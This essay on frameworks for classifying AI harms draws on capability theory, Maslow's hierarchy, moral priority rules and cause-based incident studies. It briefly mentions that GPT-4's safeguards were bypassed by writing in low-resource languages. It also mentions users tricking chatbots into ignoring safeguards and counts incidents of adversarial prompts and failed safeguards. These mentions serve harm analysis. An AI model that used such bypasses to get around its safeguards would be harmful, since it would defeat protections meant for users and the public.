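Paternalism can be justified. Suppose a man is so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. The friend knows where the man wants to go, the man doesn't realize his mistake, there is no time to explain, and a tug on the arm is less bad than a trip in the wrong direction. London and Heidari require all four conditions. Software that blocks scam calls could meet them if its user had installed it for that purpose. An AI system that guesses what its user really wants will often fail to meet the first condition, because its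 guess may be wrong.

These five categories help determine who is to blame, but they classify ways of treating people, not losses. In this respect they resemble the cause-based schemes. Deception could deprive one person of her savings and damage another's health. A person can also suffer a serious loss without any of the five, as Ruth did when the taxi company bought a poor voice assistant. Exploitation is even harder to connect to a loss, since someone may freely accept an unfair offer that improves her life. London and Heidari argue that this still violates Condition 1 because affiliation includes fair treatment. Affiliation then covers everything from friendship to fair pay, which is too much for one category.

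### CA-CI and the EU's rights assessments

Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026), in *CA-CI*, combine Nussbaum's thresholds with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. A patient's test results may go to her doctor but not to her employer. An assessor identifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves. Roemmich and colleagues add purpose as a sixth item, because a company can reuse a model for something new while the other five stay the same. They also require that no use of information push anyone below the threshold for any of the ten capabilities.

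To apply this standard, an assessor asks whether people can still turn their resources and rights into each capability:

- If conversion is impossible, the practice violates human dignity.
- If conversion is impaired but the problem is remediable, the risk is high and the organisation must reduce it.
- If conversion is possible, the practice is legitimate, provided that it also suits its setting.

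The test fits the EU's AI Act well. The Act bans some practices and permits others, classed as "high-risk", with safeguards. It also requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Roemmich and colleagues point out that the Act gives assessors little help in deciding where high risk ends and unacceptable risk begins. Under their test, a risk is high if a system may damage a capability, and unacceptable if the system will foreseeably push someone below a threshold.

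The main example is software that assigns workers' shifts using performance scores. The scores draw on annual reviews, data about who messages whom, and sensors that estimate stress and fatigue. For each kind of data, the assessor identifies the capabilities it could affect and the corresponding rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The sensors may threaten bodily integrity, and with it the rights to freedom of thought and non-discrimination. Tracking messages may discourage colleagues from talking to each other, which affects affiliation and therefore the rights to private life and free association. If workers can't really refuse the sensors, the assessor may conclude that this part of the system is unacceptable. The employer could then remove the sensors and keep the rest of the system.

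This is more useful than a verdict on the whole system because it identifies what to change. It can also reveal gaps in the law. The Act bans most emotion recognition at work based on biometric data such as faces or voices. The ban may not cover an employer who infers emotions from the text of workers' emails, although the workers could lose much the same freedom.

The three-way test doesn't cover a practice that makes conversion permanently harder but not impossible, such as closing every bank branch except one 40 kilometres away. Conversion also differs between people, so the same shift-scheduling software could fall under all three headings in one workplace. A young single man might cope easily, a parent might need fixed hours, and a worker with epilepsy might have to leave. Roemmich and colleagues present their scheduling system as an illustration rather than a trial, and they recognise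 that researchers still have to identify the relevant conversion factors and check whether assessments made this way agree with the judgements of regulators and the people affected.

### Applications in medicine and language technology

Developers of AI systems make assumptions about their users' conversion factors, often without noticing. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, propose that auditors check for those assumptions. They discuss a widely used American algorithm that predicted which patients would need extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. The algorithm measured need by past spending on health care. That works reasonably well for people who can get care when they are ill, but people without insurance or a nearby clinic may be very ill and spend little.

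"Racial bias" is an accurate label for this case, but the capability analysis also identifies the missing conversion factor, access to health care. This suggests measuring illness directly. On this analysis, the algorithm would also underrate White patients who lack access to care, and an audit by race alone could miss them.

Ratti and Graves propose an audit in four steps. Developers document how they built the system. Software then searches the documents for passages that involve conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists interpret those passages, then meet with the developers to discuss changes.

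The example used to illustrate the audit is an imaginary programme that uses medical records to choose diabetes patients for free meal deliveries. The developers might assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave, which would exclude people in insecure housing. They might also discard scanned paper records because they are full of errors, which would exclude patients from poorer areas whose clinics still use paper. These faults are plausible, and an accuracy test on the remaining records would not find them. But nobody has yet shown that the audit finds such faults more reliably than existing methods.

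Language can be a conversion factor too. Nigatu and Talat (2024), in *A Capabilities Approach to Studying Bias and Harm in Language Technologies*, consider what happens when developers offer systems built for English to speakers of languages that researchers have mostly ignored. Safeguards may not work in those languages. One earlier study found that people could bypass GPT-4's by writing in languages with little training data. Nigatu and Talat argue that researchers who evaluate such systems often disregard what a community needs from them and what counts as bias there. Their paper is an extended abstract that argues for the capabilities approach, so it is a starting point for a method.

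### A small test of three health tools

Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to real users in *CARE*. They asked 12 people aged 18 to 62 to research a question about sexual or reproductive health, such as whether birth control causes depression. Each person spent up to ten minutes with each of three tools: Google Search, ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) and Layla's Got You, an older kind of chatbot that gives fixed answers to keywords. The researchers observed and interviewed the participants, then linked their comments to eight of Nussbaum's capabilities, leaving out play and other species.

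The main result is that the same feature helped some people and hindered others. Google's list of sources let participants choose whom to trust, which the researchers counted as a gain in practical reason, but some found it too much to read. ChatGPT's confident tone persuaded one participant to believe answers that she knew she shouldn't fully trust. Another, who was sceptical of AI, wanted to check the sources independently even when ChatGPT gave them. Advice to see a doctor reassured one participant, while another said she would ignore it in an urgent situation. An average satisfaction score would hide these differences.

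With only 12 participants, most of them highly educated, the study can show that such differences exist but not how common they are. Zhong and colleagues also sometimes stretch the labels. They count frustration with a repetitive chatbot as a constraint on the capability for emotions, which for Nussbaum means being able to love, grieve and live without crippling fear. They also describe a man's bodily integrity as constrained because information about contraceptive coils didn't apply to him, though he had lost no control over his body. Without thresholds, researchers can record almost any bad experience as a damaged capability.

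### Advice that people can't use

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of whether AI systems recognise conversion factors. It uses 400 messages from imaginary people asking for help, based on conditions described in reports by the United Nations and human rights organisations. The messages never state the main constraint directly. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, and the chatbot has to work out that an emergency visa may not be an option.

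To check whether the constraints were recognisable, Iranmanesh and colleagues asked 57 people from 37 countries to read messages set in their own regions. The readers correctly recognised the situation in 94.5% of the 200 messages tested. The researchers then gave all 400 messages to 15 AI models. One of these models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also scored all the replies, including its own, from 1 to 5. On a sample, its scores agreed well with those of people from the regions (a kappa of 0.81).

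Every model scored higher for understanding the person's situation than for giving advice the person could follow. The second score was 24% lower on average, but only 5% lower for the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol (4.17 against 4.41). No model averaged more than 3.08 for safety, which measured how unlikely its advice was to get the person hurt, arrested or punished by family or employers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave much more usable advice than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.63 against 2.92) but scored slightly lower for safety (2.86 against 2.95). Some replies were terrible. When a child in debt bondage at a Pakistani brick kiln asked for help, models suggested that he communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness.

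The drop between the first two scores is hard to interpret on its own, because understanding and usable advice are scored by different rules, so a 4 on one isn't equivalent to a 4 on the other. The low safety scores are more worrying. The messages leave out the main constraint, so the results may be worse than they would be for users who explain their circumstances, though many people wouldn't think to do so.

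*HearsayBench* measures advice, not what happens to people who receive it. A useless answer gives someone no new option, but it doesn't necessarily take one away. It does harm if the person acts on it, for example if a stateless man goes to the police as advised and they detain him. It may also do harm if an agency has replaced its human advisers with the chatbot, because he then has nobody else to ask.

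### Who should write the list

Nussbaum thinks every country should put her ten capabilities in its constitution. She argues that people with very different religions and philosophies could all accept them, and she regards the list as open to revision. Sen refuses to endorse any fixed list that theorists have drawn up without public discussion. He thinks communities should use public reasoning to choose the capabilities that matter for a given purpose, though he has never explained in detail how. Other philosophers have proposed ways to choose capabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a count of at least 14 methods.

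Sen's position is attractive for local decisions. Schools, for example, might decide with pupils and parents which freedoms classroom monitoring must not reduce. For a general taxonomy of AI harms, Nussbaum's position is stronger. If each company ran its own public discussion, it could choose whom to invite and end up with a list of capabilities that its products didn't threaten. Even a fair discussion can overlook a minority. Dutch politicians were competing to be tough on benefit fraud when the tax authorities adopted their risk model, and a public debate then might well have given little weight to the families it would hurt. A fixed list would have protected those families better, at least formally.

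The two positions are also closer than they look, since Nussbaum wants each country to work out the details for itself.

Critics call both the list and its thresholds paternalistic, because a philosopher is telling people what a good life requires. Nussbaum and Sen reply that they want to guarantee opportunities, which people are free to ignore. On this view, someone who works every weekend because she loves her job isn't deprived of play, as long as she could stop. This reply is good in theory but harder to sustain in practice, because functionings are almost always easier to observe than capabilities. A reporter may write that a man spends every evening with a chatbot without establishing what else he could have done. Someone coding the report might then record a harm simply because the man doesn't live as most people do.

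For some people, functionings are the right measure. Babies and people with advanced dementia can't choose whether to eat well, so what matters is whether they do. Older children are in between. An AI toy that keeps a six-year-old from sleeping harms her even if she could put it down.

### How close these works come to a taxonomy

None of these works is a full taxonomy of AI harms. London and Heidari provide conditions and a list of wrongs, Ratti and Graves provide an audit, and Zhong and colleagues provide a method for one area of health. Iranmanesh and colleagues classify constraints on people rather than harms, dividing them into three kinds and eight subtypes. When several constraints apply, they choose the one whose removal would restore the person's freedom fastest. A taxonomy of harms could usefully adopt that rule, because a label chosen this way points to a remedy.

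*CA-CI* comes closest. Roemmich and colleagues take seven types of harm from the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, who developed them for privacy law, and link each to the capabilities it mainly threatens:

| Type of harm | Capabilities it mainly threatens |
|---|---|
| Physical | Life; bodily health; bodily integrity |
| Reputational | Affiliation; control over one's environment |
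| Psychological | Emotions; practical reason; senses, imagination and thought |
| Economic | Control over one's environment |
| Discrimination | Affiliation; practical reason; emotions; control over one's environment |
| Relationship | Affiliation; practical reason; emotions |
| Autonomy | Any of the ten |

They also describe in words when each type of harm becomes significant. Economic harm is significant when it foreseeably shuts someone out of work, property, education or basic material security. By that standard, the Dutch families' debts were clearly significant, but the millionaire's €30,000 was not.

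But the categories overlap heavily. Discrimination harms threaten four capabilities and autonomy harms threaten all of them, so two coders could easily choose different capabilities for the same incident. The types of harm also come from one area of law and concern harm to individuals. They have no obvious place for damage to a whole society, such as the loss of a free press, except through its effects on each citizen. As with Doyal and Gough's list, someone would still have to write definitions for coders and test them.

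Even then, the list wouldn't determine which harms to address first. Nussbaum holds that her ten capabilities can't be traded off against one another and that each person is entitled to all of them. Parikh asks how a town should choose between a swimming pool and a bus line to the nearest city if it can afford only one and each would give new options to different people. An AI regulator with a limited budget would likewise need some way to rank the losses it could prevent.

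## Ranking needs in a hierarchy

Doyal and Gough, like Nussbaum, don't rank the items on their list. The best-known ranking of needs comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who proposed it as a theory of motivation.

### What Maslow claimed

Maslow (1943), in *A Theory of Human Motivation*, divided basic needs into five groups:

1. Physiological needs, such as food, water and sleep.
2. Safety, which includes protection from violence and an orderly, predictable world.
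3. Love, which includes friends, a partner, children and a place in a group.
4. Esteem, which means self-respect founded on real achievement, and respect from others.
5. Self-actualization, which means becoming everything one is able to become. A musician, for example, has to make music.

Maslow thought that someone who lacks everything on this list will mostly want whatever is lowest on it. An extremely hungry man thinks and dreams about food, and dismisses freedom and love because they don't fill his stomach. Once he can rely on having food, hunger no longer drives his behaviour, and he starts to care about safety.

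Higher needs emerge gradually as lower ones are met. Maslow illustrated this with invented figures for an average citizen, who might be 85% satisfied in physiological needs, 70% in safety, 50% in love, 40% in esteem and 10% in self-actualization. Such a person pursues all five at once, and a single act such as eating can serve several needs.

He also allowed seven kinds of exception:

- Some people seek esteem before love, usually because they think that respect will make others love them.
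- Some creative people go on creating although their other needs are unmet.
- Long unemployment can permanently lower people's hopes, until they are content with enough to eat.
- People who got no love as babies may lose the desire for it.
- People who have never gone hungry underrate food. A man might give up his job to keep his self-respect and, after six months of hunger, want the job back even if it costs him that self-respect.
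- People don't always act on what they want most.
- Martyrs give up everything for an ideal.

The theory is hard to test because it makes an exception for people who don't act on their wants. If a painter skips meals to buy paint, a defender can always reply that she wanted the food more. Maslow relied mainly on clinical experience, acknowledged a serious lack of sound data, and called the theory a framework for future research.

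Maslow didn't draw the famous pyramid. In *Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?*, Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard (2019) report finding none in his publications, diaries or archive. Douglas McGregor, a management theorist, popularised a simplified version of Maslow's theory in a 1957 speech, admitting that he ignored important qualifications. A magazine for 30,000 managers then printed the speech without that admission. Also in 1957, Keith Davis's management textbook showed the needs as a flight of steps. In 1960 Charles McDermid, a consulting psychologist, turned them into a pyramid that was supposed to help companies get "maximum motivation at the lowest cost".

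The horizontal lines in Maslow's pyramid make it look as if people must complete each level before starting the next. Anyone who used the pyramid to rank AI harms would probably repeat this mistake. In Scientific American's *Who Created Maslow's Iconic Pyramid?*, three researchers recommend a ladder instead, because a climber stands on one rung while holding others.

### What people want first and what others should protect first

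People often confuse two claims about a hierarchy of needs. The psychological claim is that people who lack several things pursue the more basic ones first. The moral claim is that governments, companies and others should protect the more basic needs first.

EnvJustice (2012) describes how some people class environmental protection as a self-actualization need and conclude that poor countries should meet their basic needs before tackling climate change. But even if hungry people give little thought to the climate, their government may have good reason to, because a drought could destroy next year's harvest.

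The psychological claim about what motivates people can't support the moral claim about which needs to protect first, because a satisfied need no longer motivates them. People in a town with clean water rarely think about it. If motivation determined priorities, a regulator could ignore a faulty AI system at the waterworks until people became thirsty.

Maslow made no such moral claim in 1943. He listed the problem of values among the questions he had left open, and asked who could say that a lack of love matters less than a lack of vitamins.

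Other writers rank needs by moral priority. *Winter is coming*, a study of how laypeople think about needs, assumes that survival comes first, followed by a decent life, social belonging and autonomy. Surveys can show whether the public agrees with such an order, but not whether the public is right.

### Evidence on the psychological claim

Good evidence supports the claim about extreme hunger. In 1944 and 1945, Ancel Keys and colleagues at the University of Minnesota gave 36 healthy men about half their usual food for six months. The men became obsessed with food and lost much of their interest in sex and company. They were conscientious objectors who had volunteered to help famine victims, so they also fit Maslow's exception for people with strong ideals.

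The rest of the hierarchy did poorly in early tests. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research in 1976, including ten studies that used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which survey answers go together. If Maslow's groups were right, answers about safety should have formed one cluster, answers about love another, and so on. None of the ten found all five clusters. Three more studies, which asked people to rank the needs, only partly supported his order.

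Wahba and Bridwell also examined two predictions about how the needs interact. One is that a need becomes more important to people the less they have satisfied it. Surveys taken at a single time gave no clear support for this, except for self-actualization. The other is that satisfying a need makes the next one up more important. A proper test has to follow the same people over time, and studies that did so found no support. In one, Douglas Hall and Khalil Nougaim followed 49 young managers at the telephone company AT&T for five years. This is fair evidence against the upper part of the hierarchy, but the managers were well paid, so the study doesn't show what happens when people lack food.

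Louis Tay and Ed Diener's 2011 study used answers that 60,865 people in 123 countries gave to the Gallup World Poll between 2005 and 2010. Respondents said whether they had been able to afford food and shelter, felt safe, had somebody to rely on, felt respected, had learned something or used their skills, and could choose how to spend their time. They also rated their lives and reported what they had felt the day before.

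People tended to have met the basic needs before the others, as Maslow would expect. But friendship and respect were associated with greater well-being even among people who lacked food or safety. Food and shelter were most closely linked to how people rated their lives, while social support and respect were most closely linked to enjoyment. Diener told the Illinois News Bureau that Maslow's theory was "largely correct", except that people can have good relationships and self-actualization without fully meeting their basic needs.

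That verdict is generous, because the order in which needs take over was Maslow's main point. Also, Tay and Diener measured well-being, while Maslow's claim was about what people want. A poor country may feed its people before it gives them interesting work because food is easier to provide.

Later studies have similar limits. *Life satisfaction and Maslow's hierarchy of needs* (Pawsey, Cramer and DeBlock, 2023) used World Values Survey data on 69,000 people in 48 countries. Individuals' satisfaction with their health, money, family, friends, work and leisure predicted their satisfaction with life. In comparisons between countries, only financial satisfaction predicted it. The results don't show which need anyone pursued first, though Pawsey and colleagues regard them as support for Maslow.

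In *Linking individual differences in satisfaction with each of Maslow's needs*, people rated belonging as the most important need, physiological needs second and self-actualization last. Their physiological needs were the least satisfied, so under Maslow's theory they should have rated those most important. These averages are weak evidence about people who are starving, but they suggest that the lowest unmet need in the hierarchy doesn't dominate ordinary life.

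### An unranked alternative

In self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan describe three psychological needs. Autonomy is the feeling that one's actions are one's own, competence is the feeling of being effective, and relatedness is the feeling of closeness to people who care. Deci and Ryan don't rank these needs. They hold that people need all three to do well, so a lonely worker can't make up for the loneliness by becoming more skilled.

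They also don't think people must be safe before these needs matter. In studies in South Africa and China, Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) found that people who had satisfied the three needs reported greater well-being even if they felt physically or financially unsafe. This agrees with Tay and Diener's findings and is a reason not to treat the psychological harms of AI as a concern only for comfortable people.

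An interactive guide by a European think tank, the Centre for Future Generations' *The "Five Cs"*, applies similar ideas to AI. It has five needs, and treats autonomy as a condition that affects how people meet each of them:

| Need | With high autonomy | With low autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehend | A person searches for information | Software selects it |
| Connect | A person reaches out to others | An algorithm matches people with contacts and content |
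| Create | AI adds to what a person makes | A person picks from what AI makes |
| Communicate | A person expresses what they mean | A person posts whatever the platform will amplify |
| Cope | A person learns to manage their emotions | A chatbot soothes them and asks for no effort |

The low-autonomy versions resemble Max-Neef's pseudo-satisfiers because they appear to meet the need. For example, one in eight young adults in the United States and one in four in Britain use chatbots for mental health advice when distressed. The Centre for Future Generations recognises that chatbots fill a gap, because nearly half of young adults in Europe and the United States report difficulty getting care. But it worries that people who always use AI to avoid difficult conversations won't learn to have them. It predicts a gradual loss of mental skills, but concedes that research on this is at an early stage.

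Some evidence of AI harm doesn't fit a list of individual needs. In one experiment, writers who received ideas from AI wrote stories that readers enjoyed more, but the stories were more like one another. An analyst who assessed the writers one at a time would record only benefits and miss some loss of variety for readers as a whole.

Diefenbach, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable AI*, asked 32 students at LMU Munich what they thought they were gaining and losing in their encounters with AI. The students kept diaries for ten days, and the researchers found 173 statements about gains and 232 about losses. The most common gain was saving time (22% of gains), and the most common loss was losing skills such as critical thinking and patience (23% of losses). The next most common losses were unreliable or artificial content (14%) and reduced control or autonomy (12%).

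They then linked the gains and losses to seven psychological needs: Deci and Ryan's three, plus security, meaning, stimulation and popularity. Losses mostly affected autonomy and security, while gains mostly affected stimulation and popularity. Competence appeared among both the gains and the losses, because students felt capable when using AI but worried about the future. Ten days is too short to observe anyone losing a skill, so these entries are mostly predictions. The predictions may be accurate, but a sample of 26 women and 6 men from one university can't show how common the losses are.

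The diaries are also a useful test of needs as categories. Two coders agreed closely when they sorted statements into everyday categories such as "losing skills" (alpha of 0.96 for gains and 0.90 for losses). Diefenbach and colleagues report no alpha for the link to needs. They call that link a rough overview because one experience can involve several needs. They also couldn't link some losses to any of the seven needs. Job losses, for instance, went under "societal issues", although an unemployed person can lose security, competence and friends.

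Neither scheme has a category for food or housing, so neither could replace Doyal and Gough's list.

### The argument for putting survival first

The moral case for a hierarchy doesn't depend on psychology. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. People must be alive to have any other good, such as friendship or political freedom.
2. Someone who dies therefore loses all those goods as well.
3. Losing everything is worse than losing one thing.
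4. People should deal with threats of worse losses before threats of lesser ones.
5. Threats to survival should therefore come before all other threats.

Step 3 is usually true, but it assumes that the life someone would otherwise have had is worth living. A prisoner facing torture until he dies might reasonably prefer to die sooner.

The serious mistake is in step 4, which considers how severe a threat is but not how likely it is or how many people it would harm. The reasonable view that death is worse for a person than losing the vote compares two certain losses to one person. It is no reason to put a slight risk to one life ahead of a certain loss to millions.

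The argument also supports less of the hierarchy than it seems to. Being alive is a precondition of having friends and voting, but housing isn't, because a woman who loses her home can still do both. Someone who wants to rank housing above friendship needs a different argument.

### A tiny risk of death against the freedom of millions

Under lexical priority, no amount of a lower-ranked good can outweigh any shortfall in a higher-ranked one. Suppose an agency can fund only one of two projects. It could correct an error in hospital software that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one patient, or stop a surveillance system that will certainly end free elections and public protest for 50 million people.

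If survival has lexical priority over political freedom, the agency must correct the software. To reach the same answer by weighing the losses, one would have to believe that a single death is worse than 50 trillion people losing their political freedom. Fifty trillion is about 6,000 times the world's population.

Losing free elections would be a disaster for 50 million people even if the dictatorship never killed anybody, but the lexical rule would count that loss only as a tiebreaker. A defender could reply that dictatorships kill people, so the surveillance system threatens survival too. That is probably true of most dictatorships, but it doesn't address how the rule treats the loss of elections itself.

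Another reply is to ignore very small risks, for example any below one in 100,000. But it is hard to decide whose risk to measure. Suppose a product gives each of 50 million users a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If the limit applies to each user's risk, the agency ignores the product, although it will kill about 50 people. If it instead applies to the chance that anyone dies, almost every widely used product exceeds it, and the agency never addresses threats to political freedom.

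The philosopher John Rawls noticed this general problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A lexical rule works only if people can fully satisfy the first requirement and move on to the next, and nobody can reduce the risk of death to zero. Rawls ranked basic liberties above economic gains, nearly the reverse of Maslow's order, but only for societies wealthy enough for people to exercise those liberties.

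Few people live by a lexical rule, which gives a higher-ranked need absolute priority over those below it. Driving a few hundred miles to see a friend carries a roughly one-in-a-million risk of death, and most people would think the visit worth it.

The case for putting survival first is strongest for human extinction, because everyone would lose everything and nobody would be left to recover. Even then, choosing between a small chance of extinction and a certain dictatorship should depend on how small the chance is and how long the dictatorship would last, but lexical priority rules out considering either.

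### Weights and limits

An alternative is to give each kind of loss a weight and multiply that weight by the probability of the loss and the number of victims. If one death counts as much as 1,000 people losing their political freedom, the surveillance system has by far the larger expected harm, so the agency would stop it.

Weighting needs can also lead to terrible conclusions, because enough trivial losses will outweigh a death. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician who is injured in a television station during a football match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. In a deadlier version, he will die unless the station interrupts the broadcast. If one death counts as much as interrupting the match for a million viewers, interrupting it for 50 million counts fifty times as much as his death.

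One solution is to weigh a smaller loss against a greater one only when the smaller loss is serious enough to compare. A loss of political freedom can then outweigh a small risk of death, but no number of interrupted matches can outweigh a certain death.

| Rule | Tiny risk of one death, or political freedom for 50 million | One certain death, or a match for 50 million viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical priority for survival | Prevent the risk of death | Save the technician |
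| Weights alone | Protect political freedom | Continue the match |
| Weights, with trivial losses excluded | Protect political freedom | Save the technician |

Somebody still has to decide which losses are trivial, and some cases will be borderline. The thresholds in a theory of needs are a reasonable place to draw the line. An agency could weigh a loss against a death only if the loss leaves somebody below the threshold for a need, no matter which need it is.

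Thresholds also allow an agency to consider how far each person has fallen below them. A hierarchy puts any shortage of food above any loss of love, so an adult who misses lunch because of a delayed benefit payment would come before a child whom officials wrongly take from her parents. An agency that compared how severe each shortfall was and how long it lasted would help the child first.

### Shue on liberty and subsistence

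The American philosopher Henry Shue challenged the idea that political freedom can wait until people have enough to eat. In *Basic Rights* (1980) he called a right basic if people can't enjoy any other right without it. Physical security and subsistence both qualify, since others can use threats or hunger to stop people from exercising their other rights. He also argued that some liberties qualify for the same reason, including freedom of movement and effective participation in the decisions that control one's security and subsistence.

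His argument depends on the difference between having food and having a right to it. Suppose a dictator feeds everybody well. To enjoy a right to food, people also need some guarantee that the supply will continue. If the dictator stops it, they must be able to complain, organise and make somebody respond. Without those liberties, they have food only as long as the dictator wants to provide it.

Maslow described freedom of speech, freedom to seek information, justice and fairness as preconditions for satisfying basic needs. He thought that people react to losing these preconditions almost as if the needs themselves were threatened. The pyramid does not include them.

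Amartya Sen's work on famine supports Shue's argument. Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because journalists report hunger early and governments fear losing elections. China had neither democracy nor a free press during the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people.

However, China later greatly reduced poverty without free elections, and democratic India has had widespread malnutrition. Political freedom is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for people to eat. Shue could accept this, because he was asking whether people's access to food is secure. His argument is more convincing the more that security matters, and it matters a great deal to families that depend on the state, such as the Dutch parents who had no effective way to challenge a decision.

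If Shue is right, the surveillance system that ends protest also makes 50 million people's food, housing and safety less secure. An analyst who classified it only as a threat to "political freedom", near the top of a pyramid, would underestimate the harm. Shue's argument doesn't cover every liberty, though. A filter that blocks foreign films takes away something people may value, but it doesn't affect their ability to demand food, so the case against it has to depend on what the films are worth to them.

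## Whether prevention requires sorting by cause

An agency that has decided which losses matter most still has to stop them from happening, so it needs to know what brings them about. This is the basis of the best argument for cause-based taxonomies:

1. A taxonomy of AI risks exists to help people prevent harm.
2. People prevent harm by acting on its causes.
3. They should therefore sort AI risks by cause.

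The first premise is only partly true, and the second is much stronger. People also use taxonomies to decide whom to help or compensate, and an office that helps families who can't pay the rent may not need to know whose software was at fault. Prevention also costs money, and nobody can tell which causes are worth addressing without knowing how much harm each one does.

### Six mechanisms and their remedies

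CSET supports the second premise in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* by showing that different causes need different remedies. It studied more than 200 incidents in depth and found six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Example | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design: a developer builds a system to do harm | An app makes fake nude pictures | Bans, or strict rules where society accepts the harm, as in defence |
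| Misuse: a user does harm that the developer didn't intend | State-backed hackers use ChatGPT for phishing | Limits on outputs and access |
| Attacks on AI systems: somebody exploits a security weakness | Users trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards | Backups, so that no important decision depends on one input |
| AI failures: a system makes errors or gives biased results | Faulty face recognition leads to wrongful arrests | Testing, standards and a way to challenge decisions |
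| Failures of human oversight: supervisors don't correct a system's errors | Reviewers accept false accusations of cheating | Better interfaces and working conditions |
| Integration harm: a system works as intended but doesn't suit its setting | Starbucks's scheduling software gives workers unpredictable hours | Assessing the effects before using the system |

The cheating case involved English tests for immigrants to the UK. The testing organisation, ETS, used voice recognition to find people who had taken the test for others, and the software flagged 97% of the recordings. That figure should have made the reviewers suspicious of the software, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid. The government then cancelled visas and began deportations. More accurate software would have helped, but so would a rule requiring someone to check the overall results before anyone loses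 a visa.

The Chicago police introduced ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, doubling the number, and officers took longer to reach people who had called 911. A test of how well the system recognises gunshots would not have revealed these effects.

These cases are good evidence that people who want to prevent harm need to know its cause, but outsiders often can't determine it. When CSET classified a random sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved AI failures, but 48 could have been either harm by design or misuse, because nobody outside could tell whether someone had built a model to do harm or misused an ordinary one. A regulator needs that distinction to decide whether to pursue the developer or the user, though it makes no difference to a woman whose fake nude picture is circulating.

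### What went wrong in 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed data on causes and harms together. It covers 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video, drawn from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Two of the researchers coded each incident for up to two harms, up to two kinds of victim and every failure mode that applied, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

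They found 14 failure modes, which they grouped by stage:

| Stage | Incidents | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86); poor training data (25); heavy demand for resources (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, or presenting false statements as fact (56); not meeting users' expectations (36); weakness against adversarial prompts (19); failed safeguards (13); lack of common sense (2) |
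| Release | 9 | Uses the developer didn't anticipate (6); unclear information about what the system can do (3) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80); improper use, such as a professional not checking the output (23); disputes over whether someone used AI (7) |

Some stage totals are lower than the sum of their failure modes, presumably because an incident with two failures at one stage counts only once. Malicious use was three and a half times as common as hallucination, so a developer who worked only on accuracy would address a small share of these incidents.

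The same incidents produced 41 kinds of harm in 12 categories:

| Category of harm | Times recorded | Most common harm within it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdening, as when AI-written stories flood a magazine (26) |
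| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | Lost money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Cyberattacks; exclusion (11 each) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution; excessive energy use (1 each) |

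Most victims were not using the system. Autonomy harms fell on people or organisations other than the user in all but one case. Hallucination was the most common failure when the victims were users or developers, while malicious or unwelcome use was the most common when the victims were others. Tests of a model's accuracy therefore mostly protect its users. Li and colleagues also see an incentive problem, because people can enjoy the benefits of generative AI while others bear most of the harm.

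The counts don't show how common these harms are. Journalists may over-report deepfakes, and employees who secretly use AI at work have a reason to hide it. The researchers also call their analysis "strictly correlative", because an incident report rarely proves that a particular failure caused the harm.

An earlier study by Julia de Miguel Velázquez and colleagues (2024) reached nearly opposite conclusions about causes and victims. It used language models to classify 639 incident reports involving AI of all kinds. Most harms weren't malicious, and the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technologies studied. A car's autopilot can kill its own driver, for example, whereas a voice cloner mostly harms other people. They point out that a study of speech generators also found that most victims weren't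 users.

This explanation is plausible, because CSET's random sample also covered AI of all kinds and most of its incidents were also unintentional. But the two studies differ in other ways, including whether people or language models did the coding. To settle the question, researchers would have to use the same definitions and coders for both kinds of AI.

The most common cause depends on which incidents one counts. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,524 reports covering 171 occupational tasks. Its title suggests a focus on small design mistakes rather than criminal use. An employer who based priorities on the data on generative AI might prepare for the wrong problem.

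### What deepfakes do to different people

A deepfake is an AI-generated image, recording or video that imitates a real person. In the data from Li and colleagues, deepfakes account for most of the incidents that combine malicious use with autonomy, political, psychological or financial harm. The same technique, used maliciously, can therefore lead to very different losses:

| Use of a deepfake | What the victims lose | What would help them |
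|---|---|---|
| Fraud, such as impersonating a company's executives | Money | A bank that stops the transfer, or reimbursement |
| Pornographic pictures of someone who didn't consent | Peace of mind, and perhaps friends or schooling | Removal of the pictures, counselling and protection from whoever made them |
| False stories about politicians or voters | Reliable information before an election | A quick correction from a source that voters trust |

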